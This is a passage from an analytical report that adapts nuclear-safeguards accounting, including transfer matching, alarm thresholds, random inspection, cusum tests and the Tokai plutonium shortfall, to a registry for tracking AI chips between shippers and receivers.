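The results also change over time. On day 18 the receiver has read only the labels, so all eight chips in server C seem to be present and the registry can provisionally link 796 chips. The problem with the other four doesn't show up until day 30, when the servers are running. If the registry had closed the transfer on day 18, perhaps nobody would have looked at it again.

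The four unconfirmed chips shouldn't count as missing, because the receiver has found four objects with the right labels. They may be faulty genuine chips or fakes, or Nvidia's certificate service may have been unavailable. The match rate would be 99.5% if they were counted as matched and 99% if they weren't. Either rate sounds reassuring but doesn't include the three undeclared chips, so the registry should give the number in each category instead of one percentage.

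### Shipments that are still on the way

A transfer may look unmatched only because the second report isn't due yet. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must send the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. If a drum of nuclear material leaves on 30 June and arrives on 5 July, the shipper's report is due by 30 July and the receiver's by 30 August. The IAEA could wait a month for the second report even though neither party was late.

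A chip registry would face the same problem whenever it calculated its totals. On day 14 of the hypothetical shipment, for example, the 800 chips would still be in transit. Their entry should include an expected arrival date and a deadline for the receiver's report, so that staff can tell whether the shipment is overdue.

Cain and colleagues recommend that a state's software flag any report of a domestic shipment or receipt if the matching report doesn't arrive within a set time. For foreign transfers, they want operators to alert the state to unconfirmed deliveries, allowing for longer journeys. Exporters have a strong interest in these confirmations. The United States, for example, has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, on condition that nobody uses it for military purposes. Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing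 Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics*, call prompt, accurate confirmation of receipt a key safeguard in this trade.

### Split and merged shipments

One shipment can produce several receipts. Suppose an airline sends 60 of the 100 servers on one flight and the other 40 on a flight three days later. The receiver reports 480 chips and then 320. The matching software should keep the transfer open after the first receipt and report any remaining chips as missing only when the receiver declares the delivery complete or the deadline passes. If it allowed only one receipt per shipment, it would report 320 chips missing after the first receipt and have no shipment to match with the second.

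Shipments can also merge. If a freight company combines the 800 chips with 400 from another supplier, the receiver may sign for one delivery of 1,200. Cain and colleagues note that a matched set can contain several shipments and several receipts. With bulk material, shipments of 10 kg and 20 kg would equal receipts of 5 kg, 10 kg and 15 kg in total, but the weights alone wouldn't prove which material went where. But each chip's identifier can be traced to one shipper's list, whichever crate or delivery the chip arrived in.

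Individual identifiers also help if the receiver reorganises the goods before reporting them. If a data centre redistributes 16 GPUs between two servers, the matching software can still find all 16, provided it compares the individual GPUs as well as the servers. A plant that mixes two drums of powder can't be checked this way, because mixing destroys the original batches.

### Corrections that leave a trace

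Honest parties will make mistakes, so the registry has to allow corrections, but it should never let anyone overwrite an earlier report. The IAEA's reporting system is a good model. Each correction has to cite the entry it changes. Sites number their reports in one continuous series, so a missing report leaves a gap, and they also number the entries within each report. To cancel an entry, the site files another that marks it as inactive, and the original remains on file.

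Suppose a second look at server A shows that staff mistyped one of the three undeclared serial numbers, and that the chip is one of the three missing from that server. The receiver files a correction that cites the original line. The number of missing chips falls from four to three, and the number of undeclared chips falls from three to two. The difference between the counts is still one, so someone who tracked only the totals wouldn't know anything had changed.

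Corrections become less reliable once the receiver knows what the verifying body expects. National authorities told Gilligan and colleagues that they wanted the IAEA to explain in more detail why particular transfers failed to match, so that they could improve their reports. But if the verifying body told a dishonest data centre which four serial numbers were missing, the data centre could add them to its list and call the omission a clerical error. It would be safer to ask the data centre to read server A again without telling it the expected numbers. The registry could also require a fresh attestation before accepting any chip that the receiver added after seeing the shipper's list.

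### Comparing lists without publishing them

A list of chips with dates and sites shows how fast a data centre is growing, which governments and companies may not want their rivals to know. The shipper and receiver already know most of this about their own transfer, so the information mainly needs protection from other states and companies, and in some cases from the verifying body's own staff.

The receiver also shouldn't see the shipper's list of chips before filing its own, for the same reason that Coggshall's laboratories measured uranium without knowing the shipper's values. One solution is for each party to send its list in a sealed report to the verifying body, which reveals neither list until it has both. The packing list in the hypothetical shipment would have to change, because it gives the identifier of every chip. It could give only the server numbers, which warehouse staff need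 to check the delivery, and leave the chip identifiers to the sealed reports.

Sealed reports require trust in the verifying body, whose staff could leak the first list or alter it. A cryptographic commitment reduces the risk of both. The shipper combines its list with a long random number, r, and computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the two together:

- commitment = Hash(r, list)

The shipper publishes the fingerprint on day 10 and keeps the list and the random number r secret. The receiver does the same with its own list on day 18. Both then send their lists and random numbers to the verifying body, which recalculates the fingerprints. Changing even one digit of a list would produce a different fingerprint, so neither party can adjust its list after learning about the other's. Other states can see that the reports exist but can't read them.

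The random number is essential because serial numbers are easy to guess. If serial numbers had 13 digits and a state published a plain hash of each one, a computer testing a billion numbers per second would try every possibility in under three hours. Including a secret 256-bit random number in the hash makes this search infeasible.

Commitments fix the contents of the lists but don't compare them. If the parties don't want the verifying body to see the identifiers at all, they could agree on a secret key, k, for the transfer and turn each identifier into a tag:

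- tag = Hash(k, identifier)

A chip gets the same tag from the shipper and the receiver. In the example, the verifying body would find 796 tags on both lists, four only on the shipper's and three only on the receiver's, without learning any serial numbers. An inspector who wanted to examine a particular chip could ask the parties to reveal the identifier behind its tag.

A new key for each transfer would give the same chip a different tag each time, so the verifying body could no longer spot a chip that appeared at two sites at once. Using one key for all transfers would solve this, but every shipper and receiver would then have the key and could test guessed serial numbers against anyone's tags. It may be more practical for the verifying body to hold the full lists under strict confidentiality rules and for the states to keep the commitments, so that they can detect any later change to the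 lists.

### The 2019 shared-ledger prototype

At a US government laboratory, Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues built a shared ledger for nuclear transfers, described in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (2019). States would post their shipments and receipts on it as they happened, instead of sending monthly reports. New entries go at the end, and cryptographic links between entries make any change to an old one evident. The team tested the ledger on simulated transfers between eight material balance areas, including split and merged shipments.

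Each record starts as "unmatched". When a state posts a receipt, the software looks for an open shipment with the same batch name, the same element and the right sites. It then scores the pair:

- score = 1 − mass penalty − time penalty − items penalty

The penalties grow with the differences in weight, date and number of items. Users can decide how much each penalty counts and set a tolerance for small differences in weight and timing. The initial time tolerance was 60 days. A pair with a high score is marked "matched", and one with a lower score is marked "partial". The IAEA can see the reasons, so inspectors know what to look for. If a state corrects a record, the old version stays on the ledger, marked "deprecated".

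This kind of score would need changes to work for chips. If the items penalty were the proportional difference in counts, 800 chips against 799 would score 0.99875. Comparing identifiers would be only slightly better, since the two lists share 796 of 803 distinct identifiers, which gives 0.991. A threshold of 0.99 would accept either result, even though seven chips are unexplained. For countable items, the registry should flag every exception and use the score only to decide which transfers to examine first.

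The prototype also does not solve the main difficulty with foreign transfers. It calculates a score only if the batch names already agree, and receivers often use different names. Frazar and colleagues left renaming and regrouping batches for future research because they considered it part of balancing a site's accounts rather than matching.

Frazar and colleagues also did not solve the problem of confidentiality. They wanted other states to see only each record's site and submission date and whether it had matched, while weights and other details stayed private. But the matching software, when working for a state, could search only the records that state was allowed to read. To get matches, they had to let every state read every other state's records, which they acknowledge would not be feasible under today's safeguards system. For chips, even the date and site of each submission could reveal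 when a data centre was expanding.

The prototype was a small sandbox for one developer. Users on different computers could not work on the same ledger, so the tests don't show how it would perform among states that distrust each other. Frazar and colleagues also concede that ordinary software can provide immediate matching and graded scores. The advantage they attribute to the blockchain itself is a record of the IAEA's decisions that nobody can secretly alter. A verifying body could get much of that protection with a private database if it gave every state the commitments to the reports and to the body's matching decisions.

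## When a discrepancy should be investigated

Matching software can flag every discrepancy in a shipment, but someone still has to decide which ones to investigate. US nuclear rules do not require a plant to investigate gaps below a set number of grams, partly because measurement error could explain many of them. A chip count has no such error, so the simplest rule for chips would be to set the threshold at zero and investigate every discrepancy.

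### The argument for zero

The argument runs as follows:

1. Staff can count chips exactly, so two correct counts of one shipment agree.
2. Each chip has its own identifier, so two correct lists agree line by line.
3. When the lists disagree, measurement error can't be the reason, so something must have happened to a chip.
4. Anything that happens to a declared chip without appearing in the records is worth investigating.

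The claims about counts and identifiers hold as long as the receiver reads the chips that arrive. But a disagreement between the two lists does not necessarily mean that something happened to a chip, because a clerk may have skipped a line. The IAEA's 2019 guide *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* lists errors in shipping documents, faulty measurement and unauthorised removal as possible causes of an excessive shipper/receiver difference.

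A discrepancy of even one chip is worth investigating, although one chip would add almost nothing to a covert AI project. According to the IAEA guide, investigators should consider that someone may have created an irregularity on purpose, either to disguise a removal or to find out whether anyone would notice in time. For example, a thief who plans to take a whole server might first swap one chip. Even an innocent recording error can point to a serious fault in the accounting system.

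### 1,600 discrepancies from honest traffic

Suppose that holders move 1.6 million declared chips a year, in 2,000 shipments of 800, and that for one chip in 1,000 a clerical mistake makes the two reports disagree. Without any theft, the registry would record:

- 1,600,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,600 discrepancies a year

With one mistake in 10,000 readings and one reading at each end, there would be 320 mistakes in total, and about 55% of shipments would contain at least one. Both inputs are invented, and the IAEA guide gives no error rate to use instead.

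Real losses would be hard to pick out. If thieves caused another 20 discrepancies, only one case in 81 would involve theft. Sending a team to the site of each discrepancy for five days would take 8,100 team-days, about a year's work for 37 teams.

Sending a query takes much less work. If a clerk needs half an hour to send one and check the answer, all 1,620 cases take 810 hours, or about five months of one person's work. The query should resolve most innocent cases. If both parties reread the chip or check their lists, and this second check has a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake, only one or two of the 1,600 innocent cases would stay open. In practice more would, because some causes, such as a scratched label, can also affect the second check.

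It is therefore workable to ask questions about every difference between the records, but not to send inspectors for every one. The IAEA glossary makes a similar distinction between a "discrepancy", which is any inconsistency in the records, and a possible "anomaly", which is a more serious condition such as a significant inventory difference.

When the IAEA sends states their lists of unmatched transfers, it omits amounts below about 0.002 significant quantities, which is 16 g of plutonium or 50 g of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The equivalent cut-off for chips depends on the significant quantity that the parties choose. If they chose 10,000 chips, the cut-off would be 20 chips. If they chose 16 H100s, which is the cluster limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the cut-off would be about 0.03 of a chip, so the registry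 would have to list every missing chip.

### How nuclear regulators set an alarm level

For bulk material, regulators can derive an alarm level from the standard error (σ), the loss they want to detect (the goal quantity, G), and the chance that the alarm goes off when that much is missing (the detection probability).

If someone has taken G, the measured difference will vary around G. To detect the loss with 90% probability, the alarm level, A, has to be 1.28 standard errors lower:

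- A = G − 1.28σ

With a goal quantity of 50 g and a standard error of 10 g, the alarm level is 37.2 g, which measurement error alone would reach in about one in 10,000 shipments with no loss. With a standard error of 20 g, the alarm level falls to 24.4 g, and about 11% of shipments with no loss would set off the alarm. The IAEA generally keeps the false alarm probability small, for example at 1%. To do that and still have a 90% chance of detecting a 50 g loss, the plant would need a standard error below about 14 g. With a larger error, it has to accept more false alarms or a lower chance of detecting the loss.

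### Clerical mistakes in place of the standard error

For chips, the rate of clerical mistakes takes the place of the standard error. If each of N chips has a chance p of a discrepancy caused by a clerical mistake, an honest shipment will have Np such discrepancies on average. When the mistakes are independent and rare, the number per shipment approximately follows a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of √(Np). The table shows the result for 800 chips.

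| Discrepancies in an honest shipment | If p is one in 1,000 | If p is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 4 or more | 0.9% | Under 0.01% |

At the higher error rate, setting the alarm at four discrepancies would keep the false alarm rate below 1%, with about 18 false alarms a year from 2,000 honest shipments. The theft of a whole eight-chip server would always trigger the alarm, provided the receiver reported honestly. At the lower error rate, the threshold could be two discrepancies, so more accurate record-keeping would make the alarm more sensitive, as more accurate scales do in a uranium plant.

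The calculation is unreliable when one fault causes many errors. A scanner that cuts off the last digit would spoil all 800 lines, much as a biased scale affects every drum. A thief who took three chips would also not trigger an alarm set at four. Investigators may have little more than a total to work from with uranium, but with chips they can check each exception separately. It therefore makes sense to use the alarm to decide when to visit a site, and to still query shipments that fall below it.

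The verifying body could estimate p from cases it has already resolved. It could also plant errors, much as the IAEA guide suggests testing controls with simulated irregularities, such as signs of a broken seal. For example, it could ask a shipper to put one false chip identifier on a packing list. If the receiver reported that chip as present, that would show the receiver had copied the list.

### A graded response

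The scheme below is an illustration. Its deadlines are invented, and the parties to an agreement would have to negotiate their own.

| Discrepancy | First response | Time allowed | What would bring inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report | Reminder, then a call to the site | 3 working days | Still no report, or the site can't show the crates |
| Mistyped serial number | Site rereads the chip without seeing the expected number | 5 working days | The readings still differ, or the chip gives no valid attestation |
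| Missing chip | Search the site and query the shipper and carrier | 2 days | Nobody finds the chip; at once if four or more are missing |
| Undeclared chip | Keep the chip in place and search the registry for it | 2 days | The chip has no registered origin, or its registered site can't explain the move |
| Failed attestation | Repeat the test, then use the verifying body's own equipment | 5 working days | The chip fails again while the network and certificate service are working |

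A late report usually has an ordinary explanation, so it is reasonable for the registry to start with a reminder. The registry should still set a short deadline, because it can't identify missing chips until it has the receiver's list.

A typing error in a serial number typically makes the records show one missing chip and one undeclared chip, with numbers that differ by a digit or two. If the maker numbers its chips in sequence, the wrong number may belong to a real chip elsewhere, and the registry will also show a duplicate. Substituting one chip for another also produces one missing and one undeclared chip, so similar numbers are not enough to close the case. The chip should also attest to its identity.

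Speed matters most when a chip is missing. According to NRC guidance (1995) for sites with large amounts of weapons-usable material, timely detection helps resolve alarms and recover material after a real loss. Warehouse cameras may overwrite their recordings within weeks, and a driver may not remember one crate among hundreds.

A chip with no registered origin can be more worrying than a missing one, because it suggests a supply of unknown size that the register never covered. When a chip is missing, the verifying body at least knows how many to look for. A receiver that expects punishment for declaring a chip with no registered origin will leave it off the list, so inspectors should first investigate where the chip came from and count an honest report in the receiver's favour.

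Attestation can fail for innocent reasons, so the verifying body should repeat the test before suspecting anyone. If attestation keeps failing, the object in the server may be a dummy, and the verifying body should treat the real chip as missing until someone shows otherwise.

### When the receiver can't attest every chip

A receiver that lacks the time to test a whole shipment can test a random sample. Let N be the number of chips in the shipment, n the number tested and r the number that are false. Each false chip escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − n/N, so all r escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing all of them, and solving for n gives the formula that the IAEA uses:

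- n = N(1 − b^(1/r))

The IAEA guide gives an example of 1,000 items, each containing 100 g of uranium-235. A thief would have to empty 50 of them to collect 5,000 g, and testing 88 items gives a 99% chance of including at least one of those 50.

For 800 chips, the formula gives the sample sizes below. The first three detection probabilities are levels the IAEA commonly uses, and the last corresponds to b = 5%.

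| False chips (r) | 20% detection | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 400 | 720 | 760 |
| 8 | 23 | 67 | 201 | 250 |
| 17 | 11 | 32 | 102 | 130 |
| 80 | 3 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Sampling detects large substitutions more reliably than small ones. The parties have to choose r, the number of false chips they want to be able to detect, before they know whether any chips are false. For nuclear material, the IAEA calculates this number by dividing the amount it wants to detect by the amount in each item. If the parties wanted to detect a substitution of enough H100s to exceed the draft agreement's cluster limit, r would be 17, and the receiver would have to test 130 chips for a 95% chance of detection.

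Sampling reduces labour by less than it reduces the number of chips tested. Most of the work is setting up each server, and a random sample of 250 chips would include at least one from about 95 of the 100 servers. At 20 minutes per server, testing the sample would take nearly 32 hours, compared with 33 for the entire shipment.

It is better to sample whole servers and test all eight chips in each. If eight false chips were spread over eight servers, testing 32 servers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if all eight were in one dummy server, the receiver would need to test 95 servers for the same chance. Since replacing one whole server may be easier than opening eight, the sampling plan should allow for the possibility that all the false chips are in one server.

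The formula also assumes that the test always detects a false chip. If it detected only 80% of them, the sample for r = 8 would rise from 250 to 313. Reading labels would detect almost no well-made copies, so a larger sample of labels wouldn't help. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming the result by attestation from a powered-on chip.

The verifying body should choose the sample only after the receiver has filed its list. Otherwise, the receiver could put genuine chips in the servers it expected to test. If the sample contains even one false chip, the receiver should test the whole shipment, because the rest can no longer be assumed to be probably sound.

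### Staying just below the threshold

If the verifying body announces that it will send inspectors only when four or more chips in a shipment are unexplained, a thief could take three from each of 100 shipments and collect 300 chips without triggering an inspection. A threshold based on shipment size has the same weakness, because a seller can divide a large delivery into small lots.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a paper on audits, also shows in a formal model that splitting a violation into smaller parts can become the best strategy when the chance of detection depends on the violation's size.

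Adding up small losses over time would expose some of these thefts, but only after several had occurred. Random checks can catch the first one. If inspectors visited a random 10% of shipments with any unexplained chip, a thief who stole from ten shipments would have a 35% chance of avoiding a visit, and one who stole from 100 would have about a 0.003% chance. The workload would be modest, because queries would already have resolved most honest cases. If 50 cases remained open in a year, inspectors would make about five random visits.

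*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives a reason for inspecting at random. In the simplest inspection game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If inspectors always come, nobody cheats and the visits seem wasteful, but if they stop coming, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, inspectors visit with some probability and the other side cheats with some probability.

A simple calculation shows how often inspectors need to visit. Let g be the cheat's gain if nobody inspects, f the cost of being caught, and p the probability of an inspection that would find the theft. Cheating doesn't pay when the expected cost exceeds the expected gain:

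- p × f > (1 − p) × g, or p > g/(g + f)

If the loss from being caught is nine times the possible gain, the probability of being caught has to exceed 10% to deter theft. If the loss only equals the gain, the probability has to exceed 50%. If inspectors find the theft on only half of their visits, they have to visit twice as often to reach the same probability. A government that expected hidden chips to bring a decisive military advantage might not be deterred by any practical rate of inspection, though random checks could still catch it.

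The probability of an investigation can be public as long as the selection stays secret. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* assumes the auditor commits to a public rate. If the rate is hidden, people respond to their guess of it, and guessing too low weakens deterrence. States would also want proof that the verifying body was not choosing targets for political reasons. One solution is for each state to contribute a secret random number to the draw, so nobody can control the result alone.

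*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic inspection model to repeated violations with different rewards. Its example is a state that diverts nuclear material in stages and gains most when it has enough for a bomb. Chip diversion might follow the same pattern if a hidden cluster needed a minimum number of chips to be useful. The last diversion could then be worth more than the first, so inspectors would be taking a risk if they relaxed after a series of shipments without discrepancies.

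The IAEA already uses random checks on transfers. At nuclear fuel factories, operators file details of their daily operations in a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. Operators must therefore commit to their figures before they know which ones inspectors will check. In a chip registry, the receiver's sealed list could serve the same purpose.

Avellar and Grunewald propose another kind of random check for US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security would pick chips by serial number and require their holder to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. A late or missing chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to further investigation. Under a treaty, the chips could instead go to an office of the verifying body.

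Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 1,800 chips would replace about eight a year. The inspectors could also lend the site a spare. However, a few requests would rarely expose a small theft. If eight of the 1,800 chips were missing, 20 random requests would have about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. If half were missing, five requests would have a 97% chance.

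### From query to closure

The shipment with three problem servers shows how an investigation might proceed. Suppose the receiver has already corrected the mistyped number in server A.

The IAEA guide advises receivers to isolate a nuclear shipment and leave it unused until they have resolved every irregularity. That would be too strict for chips, because a chip can attest only in a running server. The receiver could keep the three servers in place, connect them for testing and refuse to release any part of them. At least two people should do the recount, as the guide recommends for receipts.

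If an item is missing, the guide recommends first searching the surrounding area and checking for movements that someone forgot to enter in the accounts. If that fails, guards control the exits while staff take an emergency inventory, which they widen to the whole site if necessary. The guide also advises investigators to interview the receiving staff and contact the shipper and the carrier.

| Problem | What investigators find | Result |
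|---|---|---|
| Server A: two chips missing, two undeclared | The shipper replaced two faulty chips after preparing its list, and still has the old ones | The shipper corrects its report |
| Server B: one chip missing | The crate's seal is intact, but no search or record explains the empty slot | The case stays open |
| Server C: four failed attestations | Three chips attest after a firmware repair; the maker identifies the fourth as genuine but broken | Three cases close; the broken chip stays on the register |

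### Deadlines and special reports

Without deadlines, whoever is responsible for an awkward case could leave it open indefinitely. US sites that report under the country's safeguards agreement with the IAEA generally have 20 days to answer a request for clarification from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the regulations reproduced with CustomsMobile's *§ 75.15*. For sites with the most sensitive material, eCFR's *§ 74.57 Alarm resolution* requires the operator to find the nature and cause of each alarm within an approved period. An operator that can't do this must telephone the commission within 24 hours, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. A chip registry could likewise escalate cases that miss a deadline instead of closing them.

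The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, requires a state to send a special report without delay in two situations, even if no loss has been proven. One is when an unusual incident leads the state to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more nuclear material than an agreed limit. The other is when containment changes unexpectedly, such as through damage to a sealed store, and unauthorised removal becomes possible.

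The IAEA can then ask the state for clarification and use its routine inspections to look into the causes of shipper/receiver differences. If the state's explanations and these inspections don't give the IAEA enough information, it can seek a special inspection, which may include additional places and records. It has to consult the state first, and that may give a dishonest state time to prepare.

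A chip agreement could require a special report whenever a chip is still missing after the first search or a crate arrives with a broken seal. It could even set the limit for reporting losses at zero, as NRC's *§ 75.36 Special reports* does for sites under the separate agreement for US Caribbean territories. The rule requires most of the sites it covers to telephone immediately about losses above the limits in their licences.

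### Evidence for a loss

A claim of theft or accident is an obvious cover for a secret sale. A police report proves only that someone reported a theft, and an insurance payment only that an insurer accepted the claim, so a holder who had sold the chips could obtain both. Physical evidence is harder to fake. If a lorry burned, investigators should expect to find the remains of about as many chips as it was carrying. If thieves broke into a warehouse, there should be camera footage, damaged locks or alarm records.

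The verifying body should also ask for the missing chip's certificate to be revoked, so that a later holder can't return the chip to the register as an ordinary declared chip. An honest victim no longer has the chip, and so has no reason to object.

### Who may close a case

The IAEA guide advises plants not to let one person both handle nuclear material and update its records. It also suggests that an independent third party may need to measure the material to resolve an excessive difference. By the same reasoning, the shipper, the receiver and their governments should not be able to close a case about their own chips. They could submit evidence and propose an explanation, but the verifying body would decide.

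Software could close discrepancies caused by simple typing errors once the chip gave a valid attestation and the site filed a correction. For a missing or undeclared chip, a second official who had not worked on the investigation should review the file. Both governments should receive the reasons for the decision and have a chance to object. The IAEA already sends states a report on each inspection, usually within 60 days, which includes any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved.

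A government's refusal to cooperate is a political problem, and in nuclear safeguards it can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), Egypt's repeated failures to report nuclear material and facilities on time reached the board in 2005 as "a matter of concern". Syria's case went further, and in 2011 the board found the country noncompliant and reported it to the UN Security Council. Repeated late reporting can therefore become an issue in itself, even before anyone shows that material is missing.

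### What an unresolved case should count as

If investigators find neither the chip nor its remains, the registry should keep counting it as a working chip in an unknown location. The draft superintelligence agreement treats broken and surplus chips as functional until someone certifies their destruction, and the registry should be at least as cautious about a chip that nobody can find. If it wrote off missing chips after a year, a thief could wait out the year and then have a chip that the registry no longer counted.

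The chip also has to count against someone's total. The natural choice is the party that was responsible for it when it disappeared, but investigators may not know when that was. In the example, the shipper read the chip from server B on day 10, and responsibility passed when the receiver signed for the sealed crate on day 15. The chip would count against the receiver unless the receiver can show that the slot was already empty. This rule would give receivers a reason to inspect servers before signing for them, although deliveries would take longer.

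The rule could be unfair to an honest receiver whose chips were stolen, so the registry should separate the count from any finding of guilt. According to the IAEA's glossary, an unresolved discrepancy may lead to a determination that declared material is unaccountably missing, which is different from a finding that the state took it. Under an agreement that capped each state's chips, the receiver's state would lose one chip from its allowance without anyone having to accuse it of cheating.

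If 1% of the 1,600 yearly discrepancies were never resolved and each involved one H100, they would add up to 16 chips in a year, the cluster limit in the draft agreement. Unresolved cases should therefore stay open to new evidence. If the chip from server B later answered a challenge from another site, investigators could visit that site and question the new holder.

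## Small losses spread over many shipments

A few unresolved cases a year may be bad luck, or someone may be taking chips one at a time. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent of such theft "protracted diversion", which means taking small amounts of nuclear material that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two physical inventories. Removing a significant quantity in a single action is "abrupt diversion".

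Chip smugglers can also spread their exports over several years. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips through mobile networks, cites a US case in which prosecutors allege that two people exported Nvidia GPUs to China from October 2022 to July 2025. Investigators reconstructed the exports afterwards from shipping and payment records.

### Why testing each shipment is not enough

In the hypothetical uranium shipment, the shipper/receiver difference had a standard error of 10 g. Suppose a thief takes 5 g from every such shipment. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag differences above about 16 g, so it would flag a shipment with 5 g missing only 13% of the time. The US rule for the most sensitive material exempts differences under 50 g, so it would require an investigation in about three such shipments per million.

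Adding up the differences makes the theft easier to see. After n shipments:

- total loss = n × d
- random error in the total = √n × s

The loss grows faster than the error because random errors partly cancel. For a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm. The total loss therefore has to equal 3.29 × √n × s, which gives:

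- n = (3.29 × s/d)²

When d is half of s, n is 44 shipments. By then the thief has taken 220 g, the random error in the total is about 66 g, and the alarm threshold is 109 g. At this rate, the thief would need 5,000 shipments to collect 25 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

Taking less from each shipment delays detection and lets the thief steal more before it happens. At 5 g per shipment, detection takes 44 shipments, and the thief has 220 g by then. At 1 g per shipment, it takes 1,083 shipments, about 25 times as many, and the thief has about 1,083 g, about five times as much.

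### Errors that grow as fast as the theft

This calculation assumes all the error is random. Systematic error doesn't cancel, so a shipper's scale that always reads 3 g high creates a false loss that grows in proportion to n, just as a real theft does.

Let r be the random error in one shipment and b the systematic error that all the shipments share. The error in the total is then:

- √(n × r² + n² × b²)

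Suppose that b is 3 g and r is about 9.5 g, so the standard error for one shipment is still 10 g. With 44 shipments, the chance of detecting the 5 g thefts falls from 95% to 44%. Even with unlimited shipments, it would not exceed about 51%. The loss would have to be at least 3.29 × 3 g, or about 10 g, per shipment to have a 95% chance of being detected.

Recalibration can recover some of the advantage. The IAEA's 1982 statistical manual describes "short-term" systematic errors, which affect only some of the measurements in a set. If the parties recalibrated after every ten shipments and each new bias was independent of the previous ones, 80 shipments would again give a 95% chance of detection. Recalibrating against the same faulty reference weight would not help, because it would reproduce the old bias.

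At large plants, even a small percentage error can hide several significant quantities. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 0.3%, or 24 kg. The smallest yearly loss the plant could detect with 95% probability would be 3.3 × 24, or about 79 kg (the paper misprints the product as 92 kg), which is nearly ten significant quantities.

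### The cumulative sum test

A plain running total is the best test if the thief takes the same amount from every shipment, starting with the first. But theft often starts later, when the total already includes the random errors of many honest shipments. If those errors add up to an apparent gain, the thief can take that much before the total even returns to zero.

Page's cumulative sum test, or "cusum", deals with this by resetting the total whenever it drops below zero. It works as follows:

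1. Divide the shipment's difference by its standard error to get x.
2. Subtract an allowance, k, so that honest shipments lower the score on average.
3. Add the result to the previous score.
4. If the new score is negative, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a limit, h.

As a formula:

- new score = max(0, old score + x − k)

The best k is half the loss the test should detect, measured in standard errors. For a loss of 5 g and a standard error of 10 g, k is 0.25. The table applies the test to six invented shipments.

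| Shipment | Difference | x | x − k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 g | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | −9 g | −0.9 | −1.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 g | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 4 g | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 15 g | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 9 g | 0.9 | 0.65 | 3.00 |

None of the six differences reaches the 16 g limit for a single shipment, but the score is rising. With h set at 8, a false alarm would occur about once in 740 shipments when nothing is being taken, according to a standard approximation. If 5 g disappeared from every shipment, the alarm would come after 29 shipments on average.

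The choice of k and h depends on the kind of theft the inspector expects. According to Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, a large k with a small h works well for abrupt losses, and a small k with a large h for protracted ones. They suggest running two versions of the test together.

A thief can also exploit the yearly deadline of most safeguards tests by splitting a loss between two years. Suppose a loss is just large enough for a yearly test to detect with 95% probability. If the thief takes half in each year, each test has a 50% chance of detecting that year's half, and the chance that at least one test does so is 75%. Inspectors can counter this by carrying the cusum score over from one year to the next.

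A leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain is an example of a loss that grew slowly. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that a broken feed pipe released solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's safeguards department noticed an anomalous shipper/receiver difference before any safety instrument revealed the leak, but only eight months after it began. The plutonium stayed inside the building, though a thief could have moved it elsewhere in that time.

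### The plutonium difference at Tokai

At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, which extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel, a shipper/receiver difference of 206 kg built up over 25 years. The government announced the shortfall in January 2003 and denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium, according to the Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall averaged about 8 kg a year, or one significant quantity.

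In April the government reduced the figure to 59 kg. The science ministry (MEXT) report *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003) confirms both numbers and explains the difference. The power stations that shipped the fuel had only calculated how much plutonium their reactors should have produced. The Tokai plant measured the plutonium, but only after cutting up and dissolving the fuel.

The ministry, the IAEA and the plant's operator accounted for 147 kg of the difference:

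| What happened to the plutonium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Flowed into waste tanks with filter washings, bypassing the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Decayed before the plant measured it | 29 kg |
| Stuck to pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Remaining difference | 59 kg |
| Original difference | 206 kg |

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry called the discrepancy a computational error. That description is misleading because the waste tanks and cladding held 118 kg of plutonium that the plant had failed to count.

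The explanation for the waste tanks has some independent support. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 on random sampling of the liquid waste. By 1998 the results had differed from the operator's declarations, and the operator then improved its sampling and analysis.

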